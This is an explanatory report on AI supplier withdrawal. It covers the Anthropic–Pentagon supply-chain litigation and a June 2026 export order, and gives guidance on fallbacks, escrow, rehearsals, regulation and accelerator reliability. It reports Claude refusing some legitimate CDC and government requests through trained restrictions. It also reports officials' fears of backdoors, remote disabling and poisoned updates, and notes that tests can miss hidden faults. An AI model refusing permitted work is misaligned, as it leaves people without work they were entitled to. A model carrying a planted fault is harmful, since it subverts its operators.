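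Other officials were adopting a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, at the same time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it. These new projects suggest that the government did not expect to lose Anthropic entirely. The case is therefore a poor test of how the Pentagon would manage without any Anthropic model.

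### What the supplier could do to a model already in use

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. Lin heard the challenge to the designation made under a 2010 law covering the Pentagon's national-security systems. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the one made under a broader 2018 law. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

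Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also negotiated with Anthropic, made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors, meaning hidden ways in. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude itself could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The word more often describes a growing mismatch between an unchanged model and the changing cases it handles.

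Lin found that the evidence contradicted most of this and that the government had not disputed that evidence. Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors and has no further role in deployment. It then cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask. The deployed model is static, so it does not change or get worse by itself. Anthropic cannot update it the way a software company updates an ordinary program. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

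The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version of the model before anyone uses it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with answers from earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

These findings rest largely on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business. No independent engineer inspected the systems for the court. But the government, which controlled the systems and had its own engineers, was well placed to contradict him and did not. It had also said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any.

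The findings also cover only Anthropic. A cloud company or contractor that operates the machines might still be able to stop the model, so a buyer who hears that the model's maker has no kill switch should ask whether anyone else involved has one.

The government changed its argument when faced with this evidence. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update and said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin treated the change as a sign that the original justification was a pretext. But the second argument doesn't depend on the first, because a supplier that can't alter or shut off an installed model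 still decides what goes into the next version.

### Rules in the contract and rules in the model

Anthropic limited Claude partly through the contract and partly through training, which work very differently once the customer has the model. The contract banned autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, but Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. An operator that broke such a ban would risk a lawsuit, but the model would keep working.

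Limits created by training stay with the model wherever it is used. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic has prevented Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. A model trained this way may refuse requests that nobody at Anthropic considered, even years after the company has withdrawn.

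The government's main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Requests about dangerous diseases can look much the same whether they come from a health agency or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Lin saw this as a fault that the supplier had promptly fixed, and noted that the CDC did not have the specially adapted Claude Gov. The same fault would be much harder to fix for an operator whose supplier has withdrawn, because the fix came from the supplier.

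Commercial Claude also has safeguards outside the model that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon therefore already lacked some of the help that most customers get from a supplier, and between versions it was running something close to a frozen model.

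Two other incidents worried the Pentagon. In one, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two bans. Lin accepted that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions, but found no evidence that it had sought any wider role in military decisions. Still, a unit that must call its supplier for an exception during an operation depends on the supplier answering.

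In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it.

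### "Trapped in amber"

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read the law as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

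Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 law is broader and applies if "any person" might sabotage a product, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing such a risk in Claude. He pointed out that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that Claude had refused work for government users more than once because of them. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

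The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Nobody can tamper with the installed copy from outside, but an unchanged model becomes less reliable as its work changes, so the Pentagon eventually has to install a newer Claude. Only Anthropic can make one, and each replacement brings the company's latest choices into the system.

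This is consistent with Lin's findings about static models. She described what Anthropic could do to a version already in use, while the majority considered the series of versions the Pentagon would need over several years. The courts also applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one.

The courts differed more over how much protection testing gives. Lin noted that the Pentagon examines every version before installing it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault. The appeal judges were less confident about how much anyone can learn about such a model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model is "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".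 Their doubts were reasonable, because tests with realistic prompts can miss a fault designed to stay hidden.

But the same argument applies to every other supplier. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. OpenAI or Google would also train their own choices into each new version, and the Pentagon would be no better able to see those choices. Anthropic stood out because it refused the contract term and asked about the operation. By replacing Anthropic, the Pentagon may have gained a supplier it trusted more, but it still depended on an outside supplier for the next version.

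An operator that has lost its supplier altogether is in the position that the majority thought unworkable. It no longer gets updates, so the supplier can't send it a poisoned one, but it has to deal with its model's ageing by itself.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law refers to deliberate subversion and deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right about this, suppliers may become less willing to tell a military customer what their models do badly, which the customer needs to know.

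The judges also disagreed about whether the Pentagon should have tried something milder. The law allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin, applying the same requirement in the 2010 law, found no sign that officials had considered any. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. But the Pentagon would have learned from such an examination where Claude was and which tasks depended on it, and it needed to know both to remove the model.

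Outside reactions mostly matched the sides people had already taken. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the later ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

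Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A reversal would come late for the Pentagon's engineers, because their 180 days had run out before any of the appeal judges had published an opinion on the merits.

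### The export order of June 2026

The second interruption began on 12 June, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude. The Commerce Department, which administers American export controls, sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the government told Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic published the terms in a statement and shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

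Anthropic could do this within hours because it hosted both models. It cut off everyone because the order restricted access by citizenship, and an online service can usually tell which country a request comes from but not the citizenship of the person who typed it. A single American hospital account might serve thousands of staff, some of them German or Indian citizens. To obey the order and keep its American users, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from each person behind every account, which no company could collect in an afternoon.

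The order named two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older models and other suppliers' models. For a simple application, switching to an older Claude might mean changing one setting, because models from the same company usually accept requests in the same form. The answers would still be different. A firm that had moved a task to Fable 5 because earlier models did it badly would have had to go without a model for that task or accept worse work that nobody had checked.

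The government cited national security. Mythos's usefulness in cybersecurity is probably part of the explanation, since a model that helps defenders find software weaknesses can also help attackers find them. But American agencies had started using Mythos that spring for the same reason, and some of the defenders who lost Mythos 5 in June were presumably protecting American systems.

The order's legal basis was open to doubt on at least two points. First, export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but it normally exempts permanent residents. The order, as Bloomberg reported it, covered any foreign national. Second, using a hosted model may not count as receiving an export, because the user gets answers while the weights stay on the supplier's machines. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised that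 renting computing power to a foreign customer is not in itself an export of the equipment or software. A supplier that thinks an order is unlawful still has to decide that evening whether to comply, and obeying first and challenging the order later carries far less risk for the company than for its customers.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Hosted access can come back quickly, as it also did for Nayara Energy in 2025, because the supplier only has to switch it back on. But customers can do little to speed this up, and on the first day they cannot know whether the outage will last three weeks or be permanent. A firm that starts an expensive move to another supplier may finish it just after the old service returns.

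For foreign governments, the order matters mainly because it applied to people by nationality. A French ministry with French staff would have lost Fable 5 wherever the data centre was, unless it held its own copy of the weights. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 worldwide in a few hours, but it could not reach the copies of Claude in the Pentagon's secured systems, which the Pentagon was trying to remove.

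### A deadline and a sudden loss

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ended access | The customer | The supplier, on its government's order |
| Time to prepare | 180 days | None; access ended within hours of the order |
| Could the supplier switch the model off? | No, on the undisputed evidence | Yes |
| Available in the meantime | The installed Claude, then manual work where no replacement was ready | Older Claude models and other suppliers' models |
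| Slowest step | Recertifying a replacement, by one estimate 12 to 18 months | Getting access back, 19 days for Fable 5 |

The Pentagon had almost every advantage an operator could want during a withdrawal. It chose the date, its supplier had offered to help, the old model kept working while engineers prepared the new one, and several rich companies wanted the contract. Even so, the estimated time for recertification was at least twice the time available. A smaller organisation with a reluctant supplier would probably do worse, unless its systems were much simpler or its testing less strict.

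Users of Fable 5 had no such period to prepare. On 12 June they could fall back only on a second model they had already tested, or on staff who could still do the work by hand. An operator that needs a year to approve a replacement can't get through a sudden loss by working faster after it happens.

Neither group had to keep an ageing model running for long, because the Pentagon was ordered to remove its working copies and the users of Fable 5 had no copy.

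## Preparing before the supplier leaves

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to obey the export order of June 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Customers could do very little in that time, so an operator has to prepare while its supplier is still there. Preparation has five steps: listing everything that depends on a model, deciding how to manage without it, saving what will be unobtainable later, getting a second model ready, and switching off the original model to test the plan.

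### Listing what depends on a model

The inventory should list functions, such as answering letters about benefits, because one model may serve several functions and one function may need several models. For each function, staff record the exact version of the model, who holds the weights, who runs the machines and who understands the settings. They also record everyone who can stop the system, which usually includes companies besides the model's maker. The cloud company can close the account, and the company that runs the login service can lock staff out. A licence key can also expire automatically.

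Models inside contractors' products are the hardest to find. Suppose a ministry buys a case-management program, and the contractor later adds a button that summarises files by sending them to a model hosted abroad. The ministry pays only for the program, so its invoices won't show the change. If the program runs on the ministry's own machines, network records may show traffic to a model supplier. Otherwise the ministry has to ask the contractor in writing which model the product uses, who hosts it, and what the product does when the model fails to answer.

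The inventory should also show which teams include foreign nationals. The June order barred foreign nationals, and HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. A similar order might therefore cut off only some of a customer's staff. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the American government over the June order, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business. A company with American analysts and Canadian engineers could lose the people who maintain the system while its users still have access.

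### Setting a fallback and a time limit

Each function needs a fallback, which may be a second model, older software, people working by hand, or pausing the task. It also needs a longest tolerable outage, the time after which the harm becomes unacceptable. This may be a minute for a model that helps direct ambulances, while for one that drafts letters it depends mostly on how fast unanswered letters pile up.

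Suppose *a* cases arrive each working day and staff can handle only *m* of them by hand. After *d* days without the model, (*a* − *m*)*d* cases are waiting, and a new case waits about (*a* − *m*)*d*/*m* days for its turn. If the longest acceptable wait is *W* days, the longest tolerable outage is

*d* = *mW*/(*a* − *m*).

Operators are more likely to get *m* wrong than any other number. An office that has used a model for two years has probably moved some of its staff to other work, and those who remain are slower without the model, so someone has to time them.

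The operator then compares the longest tolerable outage with the time it would need to bring in a permanent replacement. Recertifying a replacement for Claude at the Pentagon was estimated to take 12 to 18 months. Hardly any function can be interrupted for that long, so a manual fallback is usually only a stopgap until the operator can switch to a replacement that somebody has already started testing.

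### Saving what will be unobtainable later

An operator with hosted access can't save the model, but it can save its logs of questions and answers and its prompts, especially the standing instructions that developers write once and send with every request. It should also keep labelled cases, which are real cases with answers that its own experts have agreed on. It should store all of these outside the supplier's service, because losing the account can mean losing the data, as happened to Nayara when Microsoft suspended its account.

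The labelled cases are probably the most valuable, because the operator will use them to test every replacement. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, requires American agencies to use test data that they have defined themselves. He says the data should resemble real work as closely as possible and the vendor should have no access to it. Keeping the data secret stops a vendor from tuning its model to the test, and means the agency still has a test after the vendor leaves. The operator should also record the old model's scores on these cases, since nobody can measure them later.

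An operator with delivered weights or an open-weight model can save the model itself. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The operator also needs to save the smaller files that come with the weights, such as the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers, and the exact versions of the drivers and serving software that work with the model. Many installers download more components as they run, so the operator has to save those too.

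A useful licence key works without contacting the supplier, works on replacement machines and never expires. The contract must also let the operator keep using the model after the contract ends, or the operator may have a working model that it can't lawfully run.

To check that nothing is missing, the operator can give the saved files and documentation to engineers who did not install the original system. The engineers try to get the model to answer on an empty machine with no internet connection. Anything they have to ask for was missing from the saved material.

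### Escrow and where it fails

Many suppliers refuse to hand over weights. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's analysis of the Pentagon's AI contracts, explains that AI companies treat the model as a "crown jewel" and protect it best by giving no customer access to it. Escrow is a compromise in which the supplier deposits materials with a third party, the escrow agent, which gives them to the customer if certain events happen. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, mostly in case the maker goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

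An escrow deposit for an AI model should include the weights and any keys that decrypt them, the serving software, the filters and the installation instructions. The supplier has to update the deposit with each new version, or the customer may receive a model it stopped using two years earlier.

A government order can bar the release of the weights. If the agent is in the United States and the customer is in France, handing over the weights may itself be an export. The supplier could place the deposit in France from the start, but American export law can follow controlled technology abroad, and an agent with American business would be taking a risk by releasing the weights. According to HSF Kramer, the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to the most advanced AI models. An earlier rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the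 weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department abandoned it that May, just before most companies had to comply.

The release events may also not cover what happens. In June, Anthropic was solvent and wanted to restore its service, so an agreement covering only bankruptcy would have given its customers nothing. A customer can ask for an agreement that allows release after an outage longer than a set number of days, whatever the cause. But if the supplier disputes that the event has occurred, the agent will probably wait for a court or arbitrator to decide. Nayara waited about fourteen months for an order restoring SAP's support, which is longer than most functions could go without a model.

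Even after a prompt and complete release, the customer may be unable to use the model. Running the weights requires accelerators, serving software and skilled staff, and an organisation that has only used hosted access may own no accelerators and employ nobody who has loaded a large model. The customer can test in advance whether it could run the model by paying for a test release, in which its own engineers run the deposited model on its own machines and compare the answers with those of the hosted one.

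Escrow works best for an operator that could already run the model and needs only the supplier's permission. Even after a successful escrow release, the operator still has a frozen model.

### Choosing between kinds of independence

Companies sell several kinds of protection against withdrawal, and they protect against different things.

| Option | Protects against | Fails if | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
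| Sovereign cloud run by the American company | Some demands for the customer's data | The American government orders the service to stop | Higher fees, more complicated to operate |
| Sovereign cloud run by a local company on American technology | Many foreign demands for data; loss of the American company's staff | The American company stops updating the software, or the model's maker withdraws | Higher fees, a second company to manage |
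| Disconnected installation | Anyone switching the model off from outside | A licence key expires, or the machines fail and nobody can replace them | Machines, cleared local staff, updates by hand |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Withdrawal by the publisher, for any reason | The operator can't find or fix the model's flaws | Accelerators, engineers, all of the testing |
| Several suppliers | One supplier's bankruptcy, change of policy or retirement of a model | One government stops them all, or they share a cloud that fails | Testing every change on each model, several contracts |

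Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign versions of American clouds cost more than the ordinary ones and are harder to operate. Before buying one, a customer should check who owns the cloud as well as where it is located. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from Amazon's other data centres, and only EU residents operate it. But Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives less protection from American law than clouds owned by a local partner.

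A future data centre is no fallback at all. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, its planned data-centre project in Britain, without Britain's agreement.

A second model from another supplier protects against the most common causes of withdrawal, but only if it is ready to use. Staff need to have tested it on the labelled cases, rewritten the prompts to suit it and obtained the same approvals as for the first model. The account must already be active and have enough capacity for the full workload, because the first supplier's other customers may all be looking for a replacement at the same time. Sending a small share of real work to the second model every week confirms that it still works and lets staff see when a new version has changed its answers.

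Suppliers under one government share the risk that it will stop them all, and no contract with the customer can remove that risk. As an invented example, suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance per year of withdrawing for its own reasons, and each government has a 2 percent chance per year of stopping every supplier in its country. An operator with one supplier has about a 7 percent chance of losing it during the year. With a second supplier under the same government, the chance of losing both is about 2.2 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the government's 2 percent, so a third supplier there would hardly help. If the second supplier is under a different government that decides independently, the chance of losing both falls to about 0.5 percent.

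The events of June 2026 suggest that this risk is real. In the month of the order against Anthropic, news reports cited by HSF Kramer said that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations. A foreign firm that planned to replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 might have had to wait. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the strongest competitors of the big American companies are also American, so it is hard to spread the risk without accepting a weaker model.

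For many operators, the best second model is probably an open-weight one that they have already downloaded and can run themselves. It may perform worse than the hosted model, but no government can make the publisher switch it off.

### Switching the model off on purpose

A rehearsal should actually cut off the model, since people who only discuss an outage tend to assume that the fallback works. For a hosted model, technicians block the network connection at a set time and keep a quick way to restore it. They then measure how long staff take to notice, how long the fallback takes to start, how many cases pile up and how many mistakes people make.

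If the supplier has delivered the weights, the test is different because the model should keep working without an internet connection. Technicians disconnect the machines from the internet, restart everything and use the saved copy to install the model on a different server. With the supplier's agreement, they can also set the clock on a test machine past the licence key's expiry date. If the model stops working, the operator knows it would lose the system when the key expires.

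A one-hour rehearsal is enough to test the alarms. A rehearsal has to last more than a day or two to show whether staff can keep up without the model, because they can hide a shortage of people for that long by working late. The longer rehearsal also gives practice to the people who will have to do the work. Where a mistake could kill someone, the model needs to keep running during the rehearsal, with its output hidden from staff but visible to a supervisor who can step in.

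Contractors should take part too. A product may have a fallback that nobody has used since the contractor first demonstrated it.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to do much of this for the technology services they buy, which would normally include a hosted AI model. Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for these services and mark those that support critical or important functions. For those functions, it must have an exit strategy with a documented, sufficiently tested plan for moving the service to another provider or running it in-house. The firm must be able to leave a provider without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its services to clients.

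DORA also requires firms to consider, before they sign a contract, whether a provider would be hard to replace and whether they would rely too much on one provider or on several closely connected ones. Two unrelated American model companies might pass this test even though one order could stop both. However, the law separately requires firms to consider the risks of subcontractors outside the EU and whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent them from monitoring the service.

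Contracts under DORA must provide for the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the provider becomes insolvent or the contract ends. For critical or important functions, they must also set a transition period in which the provider keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere. The transition period protects firms well in a commercial dispute, but a provider can't honour it if its government has given it 90 minutes to stop. As a last resort, a financial supervisor can also order firms to suspend or end their use of a major provider whose risks remain uncorrected.

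A related rule, the European Union's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), requires firms to test whether they can keep their critical or important functions running, which comes close to requiring a switch-off rehearsal.

American civilian agencies have weaker duties. They must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to the National Law Review. Vought's memorandum adds rules for buying AI, which apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts when agencies renew them. Contracts must protect agencies against dependence on one vendor, for example by providing for knowledge transfer, letting the agency move data and models, and granting rights to models produced under the contract. Agencies also need processes to keep the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as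 necessary.

The memorandum exempts some of the places where dependence is easiest to miss. It doesn't apply to common commercial products with AI built into them, or to AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. Agencies only have to consider whether to make contractors disclose such use. The memorandum also exempts national-security systems, so it did not govern the Pentagon's purchase of Claude for its classified networks.

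The General Services Administration's own AI contract language took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had criticised a draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. An agency that plans to fall back on an open-weight model should check that its contracts allow one.

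The Pentagon's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, which Trope analyses, lists "sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock" among the possible aims of a purchase. If a programme will retrain a model or move it to another system, the guide tells officials to plan how they will secure rights to the training data, weights and supporting documentation. This goes further than DORA because it covers repairing and changing the model as well as replacing it. But the guide mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages without settling who will do it. It also warns that buying AI as a service complicates matters, and Trope explains that the government may then be unable to do anything to the model directly.

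Officials have to ask for these rights before they sign, when they have the most bargaining power. The Government Accountability Office gave the Pentagon this advice in 2006, after the Air Force found that it lacked the technical data to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft in its own depots. The Pentagon has been slow to follow it. GAO looked at five weapon programmes in 2025, and none fully met the department's own rules for planning such rights, MeriTalk reported. But Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) warns that a licence covering every government agency may cost too much, and suggests negotiating narrower rights for the system in question. For an AI model, an operator might ask for the right to fine-tune it for one task and to keep running it after the contract ends.

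Other Pentagon policy works against long-term independence. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing a supplier. An office that expects a new model every few months has little reason to pay for the right to maintain the old one and little time to test either.

A standard clause in US federal contracts requires the contractor to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. Such a clause would help any operator whose supplier tries to withdraw during a dispute, but Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom include one. The more flexible agreements that the Pentagon often uses for AI, including its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, don't have to include one either, so a buyer has to negotiate for it.

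### A ministry with three systems

An imaginary labour ministry in an EU country uses three AI models. The first is hosted by an American company and drafts replies to 400 letters a day about unemployment benefit. The second is a closed model that runs in the ministry's disconnected data centre and summarises medical files for disability claims. The third is an open-weight model that sorts incoming post into 40 categories. Officials worry about the first and think the third is safe, because nobody can recall an open-weight model.

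The officials change their minds after seeing the inventory. A contractor fine-tuned the post-sorting model on the ministry's documents and runs it through the contractor's own account with an American cloud company. The ministry has no copy of the fine-tuned weights, and the contract doesn't say who owns them. Officials could download the original model again, but it hasn't been trained to sort post into the 40 categories. Letters and medical files reach the other two systems only after sorting, so those systems would stop too if the sorting stopped. The post room can hold one day's unsorted post.

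The letter-drafting model is less urgent. The ministry receives 400 letters a day and has promised to answer each within ten working days. Clerks can write 250 replies a day by hand, so the formula gives a longest tolerable outage of 250 × 10/(400 − 250), or between 16 and 17 working days. The ministry could therefore keep its promise through an interruption like that of Fable 5, which lasted about 12 working days. By the end of it, 1,800 letters would be waiting, and a new one would wait about seven working days. But officials expect to need six months to test and approve another model, by which time nearly 19,000 letters would be waiting. They plan to switch to a second American model, which they reach through the same cloud account and have never tested.

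The medical model's licence key expires every 31 December, so the ministry can use the model for most of a year if the supplier withdraws in January, but for a few weeks if it withdraws in December. Only two people, both employed by a contractor, have ever installed the model.

| System | Arrangement | Who can stop it | Longest tolerable outage | Gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit letters | Hosted access | The model's maker, the cloud company, the American government | 16 working days | The second model is untested and shares the same cloud and government | Test an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines |
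| Medical summaries | Delivered weights | The supplier, by not renewing the key | 5 working days, while doctors read the full files | The key expires, and no employee can install the model | Negotiate a permanent offline key; train two employees |
| Post sorting | Open-weight model, run by a contractor | The contractor, the cloud company, the American government | 1 working day | The ministry has no copy of the fine-tuned weights | Copy the weights; settle ownership; run the model in-house |

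The ministry starts with the post because that repair is the cheapest and most urgent. The contractor agrees to hand over the weights and the labelled documents, and engineers get the model running on a server the ministry already owns. The ministry has to wait for the permanent key until the next contract renewal, when it can still threaten to switch suppliers. Testing a second model for the letters takes longest, and the ministry will need more accelerators to run that model.

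In March the ministry blocks the post-sorting model for a day as a rehearsal. Temporary staff sort the post by hand with few mistakes, but the letter-drafting system rejects every item because it requires a category code that only the model adds. The engineers build a form where a person can type in the code, and the ministry repeats the rehearsal in April.

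## Keeping the chips and serving software running

An operator that keeps running its own copy of a model after the supplier withdraws has to maintain the machines itself. Accelerators wear out, and the software that runs them works only in certain combinations.

### What fails in an AI server

A server for large models typically holds eight accelerators, each with its own memory and fast links to the other seven. The server also contains ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies, and fans or cooling pipes. Many companies make power supplies and fans, so an operator can replace these without the original supplier, much as Iran could still buy tyres for its fighters. Network links fail fairly rarely. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their switches failed each month. At that rate,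 an operator with 100 links would lose fewer than one a year on average.

Accelerators are harder to replace, and when one fails, it usually stops the other seven in its server. The serving software splits a large model across all eight, and each needs results from the others at every step. Losing the program that drives one accelerator halts the whole group (*LUMEN*, 2026). A server crash or power fault stops all eight at once.

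An accelerator's memory sits in stacked layers inside the same package as the chip, so a technician can't pull out a bad module the way they could in an ordinary server. *RangeGuard* (2026) finds that newer generations of this memory are much more reliable than older ones, but still have far more uncorrectable errors than ordinary server memory. Nvidia's A100 accelerator can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spares. Once a chip can no longer work around its bad memory, the operator may have to replace the whole accelerator.

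Most faults are interruptions, which a technician can clear by resetting the chip or restarting the server, but a permanent failure requires repairing or replacing the part. Meta, which runs AMD accelerators alongside Nvidia ones, counts failed training runs, unplanned downtime and hardware swaps separately, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). An operator planning for five years without a supplier mainly needs to know the swap rate, which companies seldom publish.

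Interruptions are frequent but usually short. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of records from Delta, an American research supercomputer. Each of its 206 servers with Nvidia chips of the A100's generation had an error about every 67 hours and took 0.3 hours on average to return to service. Servers were therefore available 99.5 percent of the time, with an average of about seven minutes of downtime a day. Technicians restarted and checked a faulty server, and replaced a chip only if the restart failed.

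Four of Delta's chips produced all 38,905 instances of one serious type of memory error, and one of them produced 99 percent. Most of these errors appeared while Delta's staff were still testing the machine. An operator should therefore put every chip, including spares, under heavy load while the supplier can still replace defective ones.

Many faults that look like broken hardware come from software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents over three months at the Chinese company behind TikTok. Only 264 were accelerator memory errors or unavailable accelerators. The largest group, about 20,000, were CUDA errors. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, and either faulty code or faulty hardware can cause these errors.

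The most troublesome faults produce wrong numbers without any error message. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines causing one such fault. An operator can look for them by sending every server the same fixed questions each night and comparing the answers. Small differences are normal, but a server whose answers suddenly differ from the others' more than usual needs testing.

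### How many accelerators fail for good

The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators, accelerator failures interrupted the work 148 times and memory failures 72 times. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts these interruptions into an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. That calculation counts each one as a dead chip, so the rate of permanent failure was probably lower.

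The same article popularised a claim that heavily used accelerators last three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the claim to a pseudonymous investor who quoted an unnamed Google engineer. He also notes that the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020.

Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, left a much longer record. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) studied its 18,688 Nvidia chips over six years and found that their lifetimes depended heavily on cooling. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and according to Goedecke, more than 95 percent of the chips in the lowest third survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of the lowest chips were still working,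 compared with a little over 60 percent of the highest. Annual losses were therefore less than 2 percent in the coolest positions and up to about 8 percent in the warmer ones. *SSH-Net* (2026), a new analysis of the same records, finds that chips in the top third of the cabinets had the worst survival.

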